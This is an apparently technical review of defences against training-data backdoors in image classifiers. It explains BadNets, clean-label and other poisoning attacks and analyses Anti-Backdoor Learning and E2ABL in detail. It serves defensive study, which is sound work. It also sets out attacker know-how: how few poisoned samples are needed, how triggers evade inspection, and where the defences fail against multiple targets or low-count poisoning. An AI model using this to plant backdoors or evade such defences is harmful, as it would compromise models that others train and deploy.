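# Defences against training-data backdoors: detecting and relabelling poisoned samples, with or without changing the model

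## Backdoors planted through training data, and Anti-Backdoor Learning

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes a machine-learning model give an answer chosen by an attacker when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Otherwise the model works normally. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoor into a classifier of US street signs. It recognised ordinary stop signs correctly but classified stop signs with a special sticker as speed-limit signs. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one per cent, so an owner running the usual tests would have found nothing wrong.

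Attackers can plant a backdoor by running the training themselves or by editing a finished model, but often they only need to slip altered examples into the training data. Developers take this data from third parties and the open web, and vetting it by hand is infeasible, according to *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026). The victim's own training run can then install the backdoor. One family of defences therefore starts from the training set, trying to find the altered examples and keep the model from learning the backdoor without losing accuracy on other inputs.

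### A poisoned training set

Suppose a training set holds 50,000 small photographs in ten classes of 5,000 each, like CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark in the field. An attacker takes 5,000 photographs that don't show aeroplanes, stamps a small patch into the corner of each and changes its label to "aeroplane". Each altered photograph is a poisoned sample, the patch is the trigger, and "aeroplane" is the target label. The poisoning rate, the share of the training set that is poisoned, is 10%. The target class now holds 5,000 real aeroplanes and 5,000 poisoned samples, so half of it is poisoned.

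Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to bring down a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $\ell = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the label on file. Write $D_c$ for the 45,000 clean samples and $D_b$ for the 5,000 poisoned ones. The loss over the whole set is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{50{,}000}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_b}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\Big].$$

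*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) splits the loss this way, and *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) calls the two parts the clean task and the backdoor task. The victim cannot see the split. The training algorithm works on the total loss and treats a stamped frog labelled "aeroplane" like any other example that the network still gets wrong.

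Reducing one sum also hardly interferes with reducing the other. The network has to answer "frog" for frogs without the patch and "aeroplane" for frogs stamped with it, and a network with enough capacity to learn both rules can push both sums close to zero. Unless it memorises the stamped pictures one by one, it has to use the patch, because nothing else distinguishes a frog labelled "aeroplane" from a frog labelled "frog". Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, give this as the reason false labels make a backdoor easy to plant.

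Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without a trigger, that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x))=y_{\text{target}}\;\big|\;y\neq y_{\text{target}}\big],$$

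where $T$ applies the trigger. The condition on the right leaves real aeroplanes out of the count. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the definition without it, and on ten equal classes a perfect model with no backdoor would then score 10%, since a stamped aeroplane is still an aeroplane. Zero is not quite the natural floor even with the condition. A clean model that errs on 11% of images and spreads its errors evenly will call about 1% of the other classes "aeroplane" by honest mistake, so a gap between an ASR of 0% and one of 1% means little.

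Most experiments poison 10% of the training set, as in the example, but an attacker needs far less. Turner and colleagues planted the patch backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model with about 75 images, or 0.15% of the set. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 poisoned samples to some 600,000 face photographs and got success rates above 90%.

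### False labels, true labels, and six attacks

The attack on the example set is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker gives the poisoned samples a false label. Anyone who looked through the images labelled as aeroplanes would notice the frogs. In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only images that belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct.

Simply stamping the patch on real aeroplanes does not work well. When Turner and colleagues tried this on each of ten classes, the ASR passed 50% for only one, even with a quarter of the class stamped. The network can recognise an aeroplane by its wings, so it need not rely on the patch. Turner and colleagues therefore made the stamped images harder to recognise, either with a slight adversarial perturbation (a small change computed to confuse a classifier) or by blending them towards another class with a generative model, but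 kept them recognisable enough that a person would still accept the label. The patch then becomes the easiest clue again. To check this explanation, they tracked the loss on the poisoned images during training. It stayed low with the patch in place and high when they removed it.

Six attacks recur in experiments on defences:

- BadNets is the attack of the running example, with a small fixed patch and false labels.
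- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second image or pattern faintly into the picture, and the version common in these experiments covers the whole of it. The labels are false.
- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, adds nothing to the image and instead bends it slightly along a fixed warping field. People inspecting its images misjudged 28% of them, against less than 8% for each of four older triggers.
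- Dynamic, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a generator network to make a different trigger for every image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another.
- SIG, from Barni and colleagues, lays a faint sinusoidal wave over images of the target class and leaves their labels alone.
- CL is the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, with perturbed images, a patch and correct labels.

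An attacker who leaves the labels correct has to alter more samples. On handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues altered 20% to 40% of the target class, and the attack weakened rapidly below that range. They put the figure needed for earlier attacks with false labels at 1% to 4%.

In the original WaNet and Dynamic attacks, the attacker runs the whole training process. Researchers who test defences against data poisoning have to convert these attacks into poisoned datasets first. Li and colleagues, for instance, used the pre-trained Dynamic generator to add triggers to a fixed dataset. A good score against "Dynamic" in a data-poisoning study therefore applies to the converted attack.

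### What the attacker and the defender control

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the threat model that most of this work shares. The attacker may change the training data in any way before releasing it, but does not know the victim's architecture or loss function and cannot interfere with training. The defender controls training completely, but has no extra data and does not know the trigger, the target label, the poisoning rate or whether the set contains poison at all. Li and colleagues have in mind companies, research institutes and government agencies that can afford to train their own models but depend on outside data.

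Defenders who don't know whether a dataset is poisoned have to run the defence every time, so it must do no harm when the dataset is clean. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* explicitly requires this, and adds that a defence should not lengthen training much or rely on a clean reference set (samples known to be unpoisoned), because someone would have to vet the set by hand.

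A clean reference set would help a good deal. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it over a training set of 50,000, in which 100 were poisoned with false labels. The poisoned images tended to have high loss, as expected, since a classifier that was never trained on the patch is unlikely to label a stamped frog "aeroplane". The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones. A defender without trusted images has only models trained on the poisoned set, and in those models the poisoned samples have unusually low loss instead.

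### Poison is learned first

That reversal is the basis of Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which Li and colleagues published in 2021 and which later defences use as a baseline. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn, trained a small image classifier (WideResNet-16-1) normally, and plotted the average loss separately for clean and poisoned samples. Under every attack, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned samples over the first few epochs (passes through the training set). For six attacks it was almost zero after two epochs; the exceptions were SIG and two attacks that work on the network's internal features. Stronger attacks and higher poisoning rates made the loss on poisoned samples fall faster.

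The trigger is easy to learn because all 5,000 stamped images share one explicit pattern that determines the label, whereas real frogs appear in many poses and some are hard to make out. Zhu and colleagues add that a network needs only a few neurons to tie such a pattern to a label, so a simple path through the network picks it up early. Li and colleagues call this a weakness that the attacker cannot easily repair, because a trigger that is hard to learn either fails or needs more poisoned samples, and both defeat the attack's purpose.

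Li and colleagues found that stopping after a few epochs and discarding the samples with the lowest loss does not work as a defence. The loss curves show averages, and some poisoned samples keep a high loss. Attacks such as Dynamic can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned samples, so the ones left behind are enough to plant a backdoor. If training runs longer to catch them, the loss on clean samples falls too. At epoch 20, under the BadNets attack, only 26% of the 500 lowest-loss images in CIFAR-10 were poisoned.

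### Local gradient ascent and isolation

ABL's first stage keeps the gap open by changing the loss. For the first 20 epochs the network minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LGA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\gamma\big)\cdot \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],\qquad \gamma=0.5 .$$

While a sample's loss is above $\gamma$, the sign is $+1$ and training proceeds as usual. Once the loss drops below $\gamma$, the sign becomes $-1$, and minimising the expression pushes that sample's loss back up. Li and colleagues call this local gradient ascent because it acts only around the threshold. A cross-entropy of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 on the given label, so the network stays moderately confident on the clean images and never fits them closely.

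The same rule applies to the poisoned samples, but Li and colleagues argue that the loss on these samples falls so much faster that they escape being held at 0.5. They offer no derivation, but the measurements are clear. With $\gamma=0.5$, all of the 500 lowest-loss images at epoch 20 were poisoned, against 26% without the change. The share rose from 21% to 100% on a subset of ImageNet (larger photographs, twelve classes), and from 89% to 100% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Setting $\gamma$ to 1.0 or 1.5 also gave 100%, although training became less stable at 1.5. All these figures are for BadNets, the easiest trigger to isolate. A "flooding" loss, $|\ell-b|+b$, which other researchers had devised against overfitting, separated the samples nearly as well. This suggests that the separation depends mainly on keeping the clean loss from collapsing.

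At the end of epoch 20, ABL sets aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images in the running example. Even if all 500 are poisoned, removing them would not prevent the backdoor, because 4,500 poisoned images would remain among the other 49,500, a poisoning rate of 9%.

### Unlearning

ABL uses the isolated images against the backdoor instead. In its last stage the network minimises

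$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GGA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat D_c}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat D_b}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where $\hat D_b$ holds the 500 isolated samples and $\hat D_c$ everything else. The minus sign makes the network worse at its own answer on the isolated samples, without any threshold this time. This is unlearning. A small subset can be enough because all the poisoned samples depend on the same link from patch to "aeroplane": a network that no longer answers "aeroplane" to 500 stamped images has mostly stopped doing so for the other 4,500, even though those are still in the training data.

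In practice, ABL trains in three stages, although its formulas suggest two. The first 20 epochs use local gradient ascent. The next 60 are ordinary training on the full dataset, including the poisoned samples, to recover clean accuracy. Only the last 20 apply the unlearning loss, at a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the initial rate. The network therefore learns the backdoor thoroughly before ABL removes it. On CIFAR-10, the isolation step took about 230 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for standard training.

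### The 2021 results

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the five attacks listed above that Li and colleagues tested, each at a 10% poisoning rate.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, ABL | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 3.04% | 85.43% | 86.11% |
| Blend | 100% | 16.23% | 84.51% | 84.06% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 18.46% | 83.88% | 85.34% |
| SIG | 99.46% | 0.09% | 84.16% | 88.27% |
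| CL | 99.83% | 0% | 83.43% | 89.03% |

ABL reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) across the study's ten attacks from 97.73% to 7.69%. Neural Attention Distillation, the best of the three older defences compared, reduced it to 20.40% but needed clean data (5% of the training set). On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, ABL lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, from 89.12% to 88.41%. On GTSRB and the ImageNet subset, it lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

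Some of ABL's gains in clean accuracy under attack probably come from data augmentation, such as random crops and flips. Li and colleagues trained the undefended models without augmentation because it weakens the backdoors, but they used it during ABL's 60 middle epochs.

Blend remained a problem, with an ASR of 24.59% on GTSRB and 21.42% on the ImageNet subset. Li and colleagues suspect that triggers mixed into the background look like natural artefacts. They say the same of SIG, but its ASR was only 0.09% on CIFAR-10. They also raised the poisoning rate while still isolating only 1% of the data. At 50% poisoning, ABL held BadNets to 4.98% and Blend to 27.28%. Few people would train on a set with 70% poisoning, but at that rate BadNets stayed at 5.02% while Blend reached 62.28% and Dynamic 69.36%.

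Later researchers have mostly qualified, rather than disputed, the observation that poisoned samples are easier to learn than clean ones. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) argues that it holds mainly in early training and that Li and colleagues did not consider different types of attack. The second criticism is a little unfair, since Li and colleagues plotted nine attacks separately, but they do report that the loss gap between poisoned and clean samples closes. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) agree that poisoned samples are easier to learn in general, but some clean samples end up with equally low loss, so no fixed threshold can split a dataset exactly. ABL avoids needing an exact split by isolating only the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. However, the defender has to fix this ratio without knowing how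 much of the data is poisoned. A larger ratio catches more poisoned samples but also makes the model unlearn clean images, which lowers its clean accuracy.

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy attacks. ABL's scores against SIG and CL do not support that description for those two attacks. But the network learns both attacks' triggers readily, and an attacker who knows the defence can use other methods, such as adding cover samples, which carry the trigger with a correct label. Li and colleagues recognised that an adaptive attack might keep the loss of the poisoned samples high, but they knew of no way to do this without control of the training and left the question open.

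### Four things to do with a suspect sample

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several extensions of ABL that improve how it sorts the data. A defence must also handle the samples that look suspicious, and there are four ways to do so.

The defender can drop a sample suspected of being poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger's HARVEY does this by training the final model only on samples it classifies as clean. ABL instead makes the model unlearn the suspected samples. The defender can also relabel the sample, replacing "aeroplane" with a pseudo-label supplied by an algorithm, and then train on it. Or the defender can isolate the sample by letting a disposable part of the network absorb the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues run a small shortcut branch from the input to the classifier and discard it after training, while *End-to-End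 Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024) attaches a second head, a small extra classifier on the early layers.

The choice of treatment depends on how much of the poison the defender has found. Li and colleagues compared several treatments against BadNets. With only 1% of the data isolated, retraining from scratch without those samples left the ASR at 100%, as did relabelling them with a model trained on the rest. Unlearning reduced it to 3.04%. They also tried isolating 20% of the data, at least half of which was clean because only 10% of the set was poisoned. Retraining without those samples then gave an ASR of 11.21%, and relabelling them gave 21.26%. The comparison covers one attack on one dataset, and Li and colleagues proposed the unlearning method themselves. Still, the reasoning applies generally. A defender who drops or relabels samples must find nearly all of the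 poison, because a few dozen missed samples can be enough to plant a backdoor, whereas unlearning can start from a small, pure selection of poisoned samples.

The options also differ in how they affect the primary model, the one meant for deployment. Defenders often want to leave it unchanged, which can mean three things. The first is keeping the same architecture. ABL does this throughout, while Zhu and colleagues add a shortcut branch during training and then restore the original design. The second is keeping the same training procedure, including the ordinary loss and schedule. ABL replaces the loss in two of its three phases, whereas HARVEY trains extra models to sort the data but uses plain supervised training for its final model. The third is keeping the way people use the deployed model the same. Guo and colleagues describe defences that place a detector in front of a finished classifier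 to reject or clean suspicious inputs. These defences leave the classifier's weights unchanged but alter how it is used, because every query must pass through the detector.

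## E2ABL: a second head on shallow layers that detects and relabels

ABL lets the network learn the backdoor and then makes it unlearn it, changing the loss twice during training. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces E2ABL, which aims to keep the backdoor out of the deployed part of the network from the start. E2ABL attaches a second head to the network's early layers and lets that head learn the backdoor. The second head's losses determine which samples the main head may learn from, and the most suspicious samples go back into training under new labels. Two of the paper's five authors, Xingjun Ma and Yige Li, also worked on ABL.

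### Where the second head sits

The experiments use ResNet-34, a standard classifier with 34 layers of weights. It has an initial convolution, four stages of convolutional layers, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. The second head branches off at the end of the second stage, so both heads share the layers up to that point and only the main head uses stages three and four. The second head has two new convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it predicts the same classes as the main head.

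Jiang and colleagues chose this position because they had noticed several channels in the early layers that respond to almost every triggered input, even for Dynamic, in which each image carries its own trigger. The deeper layers amplify the response until the network outputs the target label. If the backdoor is an easier task than ordinary classification, a short path through the network should learn the backdoor well and the ordinary task badly. Zhu and colleagues later found the same tendency when they trained a two-layer branch alongside a small image classifier. Under five attacks, the branch had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main network during the early epochs.

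The path through E2ABL's second head is deeper than "shallow" suggests, though. In the standard ResNet-34, the second stage ends after 15 convolutional layers, so this path has 18 layers of weights, as many as ResNet-18, which learns CIFAR-10 without difficulty. If the second head performs poorly on ordinary images, as Jiang and colleagues say, much of the reason must be that they train it on the full dataset for two epochs and after that only on suspected samples.

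### The warm-up and the loss-drop score

During the two warm-up epochs, only the second head trains, and it sees the whole dataset, poisoned samples included. E2ABL records the loss of every sample at the second head and scores the sample by how steeply that loss falls:

$$s=\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\frac{\ell_{t+1}-\ell_{t}}{t^{2}},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the sample's loss in epoch $t$ and $n$ is the number of epochs so far. Take two invented samples from the running example. A stamped frog labelled "aeroplane" has losses of 2.3, 0.6 and 0.2 over three epochs, and an ordinary frog has losses of 2.3, 1.9 and 1.6. (A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3.) Their scores are

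$$\frac{0.6-2.3}{1}+\frac{0.2-0.6}{4}=-1.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1.9-2.3}{1}+\frac{1.6-1.9}{4}=-0.475.$$

The printed formula subtracts the earlier loss from the later one, so the largest drop gives the most negative score. The samples with a "high loss drop" in the algorithm are therefore those with the lowest scores.

The squared denominator gives most of the weight to the start of training. Over 60 epochs, the first change carries about 61% of the total weight and the first two about 77%. Right after the warm-up, the sum has only one term, so the initial split depends on a single difference per sample. The score also excludes any change before the first recorded loss. A poisoned sample that the second head had already fitted by then, with losses of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.01, would score about −0.08 and look harmless. Judging by the detection figures below, this seldom happened on CIFAR-10,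 but it becomes more likely on a larger dataset, where one epoch contains many more weight updates.

### Splitting, relabelling and the three-part objective

After the warm-up, and again at the end of each later epoch, E2ABL sorts the data afresh. With 50,000 images it proceeds as follows:

1. The 10,000 images (20%) with the steepest drops form the suspect set $\hat D_p$. The other 40,000 form the presumed clean set $\hat D_c$.
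2. Among the suspects, E2ABL picks the 500 images (1% of the whole dataset) with the steepest drops. The class that the second head predicts most often for these images becomes the presumed target label $\hat y_t$.
3. Each of the 500 loses the label on file and gets the main head's most probable class other than $\hat y_t$. These relabelled images form a third set, $D^*$.
4. The main head trains on $\hat D_c$ and $D^*$, while the second head trains on $\hat D_p$ with the original labels.

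Suppose the main head gives a stamped image of a frog a probability of 0.50 for "aeroplane", 0.35 for "frog" and 0.10 for "cat". The main head has partly learned the backdoor, but step 3 rules out "aeroplane", so the image goes back into training labelled "frog", the most probable remaining class.

With $h_1$ for the main head's output and $h_2$ for the second head's, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat D_c}[\ell(h_1(x),y)]}_{\text{main head, presumed clean data}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat D_p}[\ell(h_2(x),y)]}_{\text{second head, suspects}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde y)\sim D^*}[\ell(h_1(x),\tilde y)]}_{\text{main head, relabelled data}},$$

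where $\tilde y$ is the new label. ABL's unlearning loss has a minus sign in front of the poisoned samples. Here all three terms are positive, and the second head learns the backdoor as thoroughly as it can. After 60 epochs, including the warm-up, the defender removes the second head and deploys an ordinary ResNet-34.

The paper leaves some details of the procedure unclear. Its printed algorithm relabels everything outside the presumed clean set, which would be all 10,000 suspects, and its list of settings puts the suspect share at 1%, while the explanation puts it at 20%. The ablations vary the relabelled share starting from 1%, which fits the version described here. In that version, the other 9,500 suspects train only the second head. At 10% poisoning, at least half of the suspects are clean, so the main head is trained without several thousand clean images.

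### Results on images

Jiang and colleagues tested E2ABL on CIFAR-10 against nine attacks, each at a poisoning rate of 10%. Five were BadNets, Blend, Dynamic, SIG and CL. A sixth, Trojan, uses a trigger computed to activate chosen neurons, and the other three (LBA, CBA and DFST) work on the network's internal features. They compared E2ABL with ABL, Neural Attention Distillation and fine-pruning, an older method that removes neurons from a trained model. Their ABL results are close to those published in 2021 (3.18% against 3.04% for BadNets), so the baseline looks fair.

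The table gives ASR for ABL and E2ABL, along with two measurements that Jiang and colleagues made at the tenth epoch. The first is the share of poisoned samples placed in the suspect set, which is converted here to the number missed, assuming 5,000 poisoned samples. The second, in the last column, is how often the new label was the image's true class.

| Attack | ASR, ABL | ASR, E2ABL | Poisoned samples missed | New labels correct |
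|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.18% | 0.17% | 0 | 83.8% |
| Blend | 16.85% | 8.95% | 20 | 76.2% |
| Trojan | 3.45% | 1.87% | 0 | 72.0% |
| Dynamic | 18.83% | 12.15% | 280 | 88.6% |
| LBA | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0 | 68.4% |
| CBA | 29.28% | 25.64% | 420 | 76.8% |
| DFST | 5.47% | 3.21% | 10 | 63.0% |
| CL | 0.00% | 0.18% | 0 | 0% |
| SIG | 0.08% | 0.25% | 0 | 0% |
| Average | 8.58% | 5.83% | | |

E2ABL's average ASR is 2.75 points below ABL's, and well over half of that improvement comes from Blend and Dynamic. Neural Attention Distillation, which needs clean data, did even better against Blend, with an ASR of 4.97%. E2ABL still does worst against CBA, which builds its trigger by mixing features that ordinary images already contain, so the second head probably has no simple foreign pattern to pick up early.

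E2ABL's average clean accuracy was 86.14%, compared with 85.48% for ABL and 85.61% with no defence. Its advantage over undefended training comes mainly from the CL and SIG attacks, where ABL gained nearly as much. Under six of the other seven attacks, E2ABL was 0.2 to 3 points less accurate than the undefended model.

On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, E2ABL had an average ASR of 4.60% over five attacks, compared with 7.64% for ABL. Jiang and colleagues could not reproduce the other four attacks on this dataset. Clean accuracy was 95.91% for E2ABL and 95.44% for ABL. E2ABL again did worst against Blend, with an ASR of 12.18%.

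On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, E2ABL reached 89.39% accuracy, compared with 89.32% for ordinary training and 88.04% for ABL. This is a little surprising, because the method still withholds a fifth of the images from the main head, names a target label and relabels 500 images. If the steepest drops belong mostly to pictures of cars, for example, E2ABL will treat "car" as the target and relabel real cars as something else. The damage evidently stays small when it affects at most 1% of the data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that leaving out the easiest images may even help a little, but a 0.07-point difference with no reported spread doesn't show that.

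### What the missed samples do

Across the nine attacks, ASR rises with the number of poisoned samples that E2ABL misses. It stays below 2% when none are missed, and is 3.21% with 10 missed, 8.95% with 20, 12.15% with 280 and 25.64% with 420. These counts are approximate. The reported detection percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each was measured on 500 images. The purity figures for the presumed clean set imply more misses, about 640 for Dynamic and 1,120 for CBA, but both estimates rank the attacks with the most misses in the same order.

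Jiang and colleagues also varied the size of the presumed clean set from 50% to 90% of the data. A larger set gave the main head more to learn from and raised clean accuracy moderately, but it let in more poison and raised ASR sharply. They report that fewer than five poisoned samples in the clean set were enough for a noticeable increase. Their reason for choosing a wide suspect set follows from this: losing thousands of clean images costs less than admitting a handful of poisoned ones. (A separate table gives results for a clean set of 70% and runs the other way, with higher ASR and higher clean accuracy than at 80%. Those numbers would make sense for a set of 90%.)

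Dynamic's ASR is only 12% with 280 poisoned samples missed, which is surprisingly low given how few it needs in ordinary training. The 500 relabelled images probably explain the difference. The main head trains on almost two stamped images with another label for every one labelled "aeroplane", so the trigger is no longer a reliable sign of the target class.

If that is right, more relabelling should help most against attacks where the most poisoned samples go undetected, and it does. Relabelling 5% of the dataset instead of 1% lowered the ASR for Dynamic from 12.15% to 5.03% and for CBA from 25.64% to 17.52%. The average ASR fell by 2.31 points, to about 3.5%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.42 points. But a defender can't assume 5% is suitable for every dataset, because if only 1% of the data were poisoned, at least 2,000 of the 2,500 relabelled images would be clean images that were already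 labelled correctly. Jiang and colleagues tested only a 10% poisoning rate, so they don't show what happens in that case.

### Wrong labels that still help

For the seven attacks other than CL and SIG, between 63% and 89% of the new labels were correct. The main head was still learning at the tenth epoch, so the labels may have improved later.

For the two clean-label attacks, the relabelling rule guarantees a figure of exactly 0%. A stamped aeroplane in a clean-label attack really is an aeroplane. E2ABL correctly infers that "aeroplane" is the target label, but the rule forbids the target label as a new label, so E2ABL has to assign a wrong one, such as "bird" or "ship".

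Relabelling works against the backdoor even when the new label is wrong. Turner and colleagues had to make their aeroplanes hard to recognise so that the network would rely on the patch instead. E2ABL trains the main head on hundreds of these pictures with the patch in place and a label other than "aeroplane", which makes the patch useless as evidence for that class. Only about 1% of the main head's training data is falsely labelled, and enough untouched aeroplanes remain for it to learn the class. ASR was 0.18% for CL and 0.25% for SIG, and clean accuracy was about 89% for both.

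Jiang and colleagues don't say how they calculated the 10% poisoning rate in these two experiments. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 images, an entire class. If every aeroplane had carried the trigger and gone into the suspect set, the main head would never have been trained on a correctly labelled aeroplane and could hardly have reached 89%, so they almost certainly poisoned fewer images than that.

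### Unlearning instead of relabelling, or neither

To measure what relabelling contributes, Jiang and colleagues replaced it with ABL's treatment and made the main head unlearn the 500 most suspicious samples. Average ASR rose by 0.99 points, and clean accuracy fell by 3.53 points. The two treatments are therefore nearly equal against the backdoor, and relabelling mainly protects clean accuracy. This is plausible because a stamped frog image labelled "frog" is a useful training example, whereas raising the loss on it teaches the network nothing about frogs.

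They also left the 500 samples out of the main head's training. Average ASR was then about 14%, which is 8.11 points higher than with relabelling. Without any defence it was 98.55%, so leaving the samples out accounts for most of the reduction, and relabelling them removes more than half of the remaining ASR.

Two results of this last experiment are hard to explain. Under BadNets, E2ABL missed no poisoned samples at the tenth epoch, so the main head should have received no stamped images labelled "aeroplane". But its ASR without relabelling was 7.7%, when ordinary misclassification would account for about 1%. For Trojan, also with no misses, it was 11.5%. Some poisoned samples may have reached the main head in other epochs, or the shared layers may influence it even when its own data are clean, because the second head has been training them to respond to the trigger. Jiang and colleagues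 do not test either possibility. Clean accuracy also fell by 1.53 points, which is a lot for leaving out 500 images in about 40,000. The drop would be less surprising if the relabelled set had held all the suspected samples, as in the printed algorithm.

The warm-up also matters. In a test with the Trojan attack, about 98% of the samples isolated as poisoned were in fact poisoned after two epochs, whereas the presumed clean set took almost ten epochs to reach its final purity. Without a warm-up, the main head was trained on poisoned samples early, and their effect was hard to remove later. Jiang and colleagues call the result a 6% "reduction" in ASR, but their explanation makes sense only if ASR rose by that amount.

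### A second head or a second model

Sorting requires a component that learns the backdoor early, but that component may not need to be part of the network the defender wants to deploy. To test this, Jiang and colleagues gave the second head's job to a separate, smaller model and trained a full ResNet-34 in the same way as E2ABL's main head. Nothing else was meant to change, so the comparison should show the effect of sharing the early layers.

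Attaching the second head to the primary model works only slightly better than using a separate model. With the separate model, average ASR was 1.14 points higher and clean accuracy 0.02 points higher. (Jiang and colleagues call the first figure a "decline in ASR", but their table shows an increase and they treat it as a drawback.) ASR rose under all nine attacks, by between 0.79 and 2.16 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. For BadNets, LBA, CL and SIG, however, ASR still reached only 1.1% to 1.3%, about what a clean model would show through ordinary errors. The two-model version averaged about 7.0%, compared with 8.58% for ABL, so it kept about three fifths of E2ABL's advantage over ABL without changing the primary model's architecture.

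Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. They argue that two separate models learn at different speeds, which may make the smaller one worse at detecting and isolating poison, whereas shared layers keep the two tasks learning at the same pace. They give no detection figures for the separate model, so the claim is untested. It also isn't clear why timing would matter much for sorting the samples, because the score uses only the second head's losses and the warm-up comes before the main head starts training. Size is another possible cause. The paper describes the separate model only as smaller, without giving its architecture. A fair control would be an independent copy of all the layers from the input through the second head.

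Another ablation moved the second head to different points in ResNet-34. The table lists those results with those of the two-model test, ordered by how much the two parts share. Changes are in percentage points relative to standard E2ABL on CIFAR-10.

| What the two parts share | Change in ASR | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (separate model) | +1.14 | +0.02 |
| Layers up to the end of stage 1 | +1.47 | +0.54 |
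| Layers up to the end of stage 2 (standard) | 0 | 0 |
| Layers up to the end of stage 3 | −0.05 | −4.95 |
| Layers up to the end of stage 4 | +0.87 | −9.26 |

Sharing a single stage was no better than sharing nothing. Sharing three stages left ASR unchanged but lowered clean accuracy by five points, and sharing all four lowered it by nine. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the shared layers then learn too many backdoor features and too few useful ones. The second head's depth changes along with the attachment point, so the table doesn't fully isolate the effect of sharing. Still, it shows a clear risk, because a well-placed second head improves ASR by about a point over a separate model, while attaching it one stage too deep makes the deployed network markedly less accurate on clean data.

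The right place to attach the head also depends on the architecture. Jiang and colleagues saw similar trends in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and recommend attaching it near the midpoint of the convolutional layers, but they say that its position and size need more study. A defender with a different kind of network would have to find the position again. If they didn't know whether the data were poisoned, they could measure only the effect on clean accuracy.

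### The assumptions behind the method

E2ABL assumes that all poisoned samples share one target label. Suppose two attackers poison the same dataset, one using a patch to get "aeroplane" and the other a different patch to get "truck". The vote in step 2 produces only one label. If it is "aeroplane", the relabelling rule forbids only that class, and a main head that has started to learn the second trigger can label a poisoned image "truck" again, which would reinforce the backdoor. Each of E2ABL's experiments uses a single attack. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) points out that almost all earlier work evaluates one backdoor at a time, although an attacker needs to subvert only a few image sources to poison a large dataset collected from the web.

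The size of the suspect set also limits how much poison the method can handle. At a poisoning rate of 30%, the running example would have 15,000 poisoned images, but the suspect set would hold only 10,000. Even perfect ranking would leave 5,000 poisoned images in the presumed clean set, or one in eight of the images there. Jiang and colleagues take their assumption of a poisoning rate below 20% from ABL, but ABL can tolerate far more in some cases because it unlearns a link from a small sample. E2ABL has to keep nearly all the poison away from the main head.

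The main head supplies the new labels and also learns from them. Jiang and colleagues justify this by saying that the attack leaves the main head unaffected during training. Their results contradict this for CBA and Dynamic, where the finished main head follows the trigger 26% and 12% of the time. The ban on the target label keeps this loop from reinforcing the backdoor. If the vote has correctly identified "aeroplane" as the target, even a badly compromised main head cannot return that label. The vote was easy in the experiments because at least 95% of the top 500 samples were poisoned. An attacker who planted only 75 images, as Turner and colleagues did with the patch backdoor, would leave at least 425 clean images in that group, and an easily learned ordinary class could win the vote.

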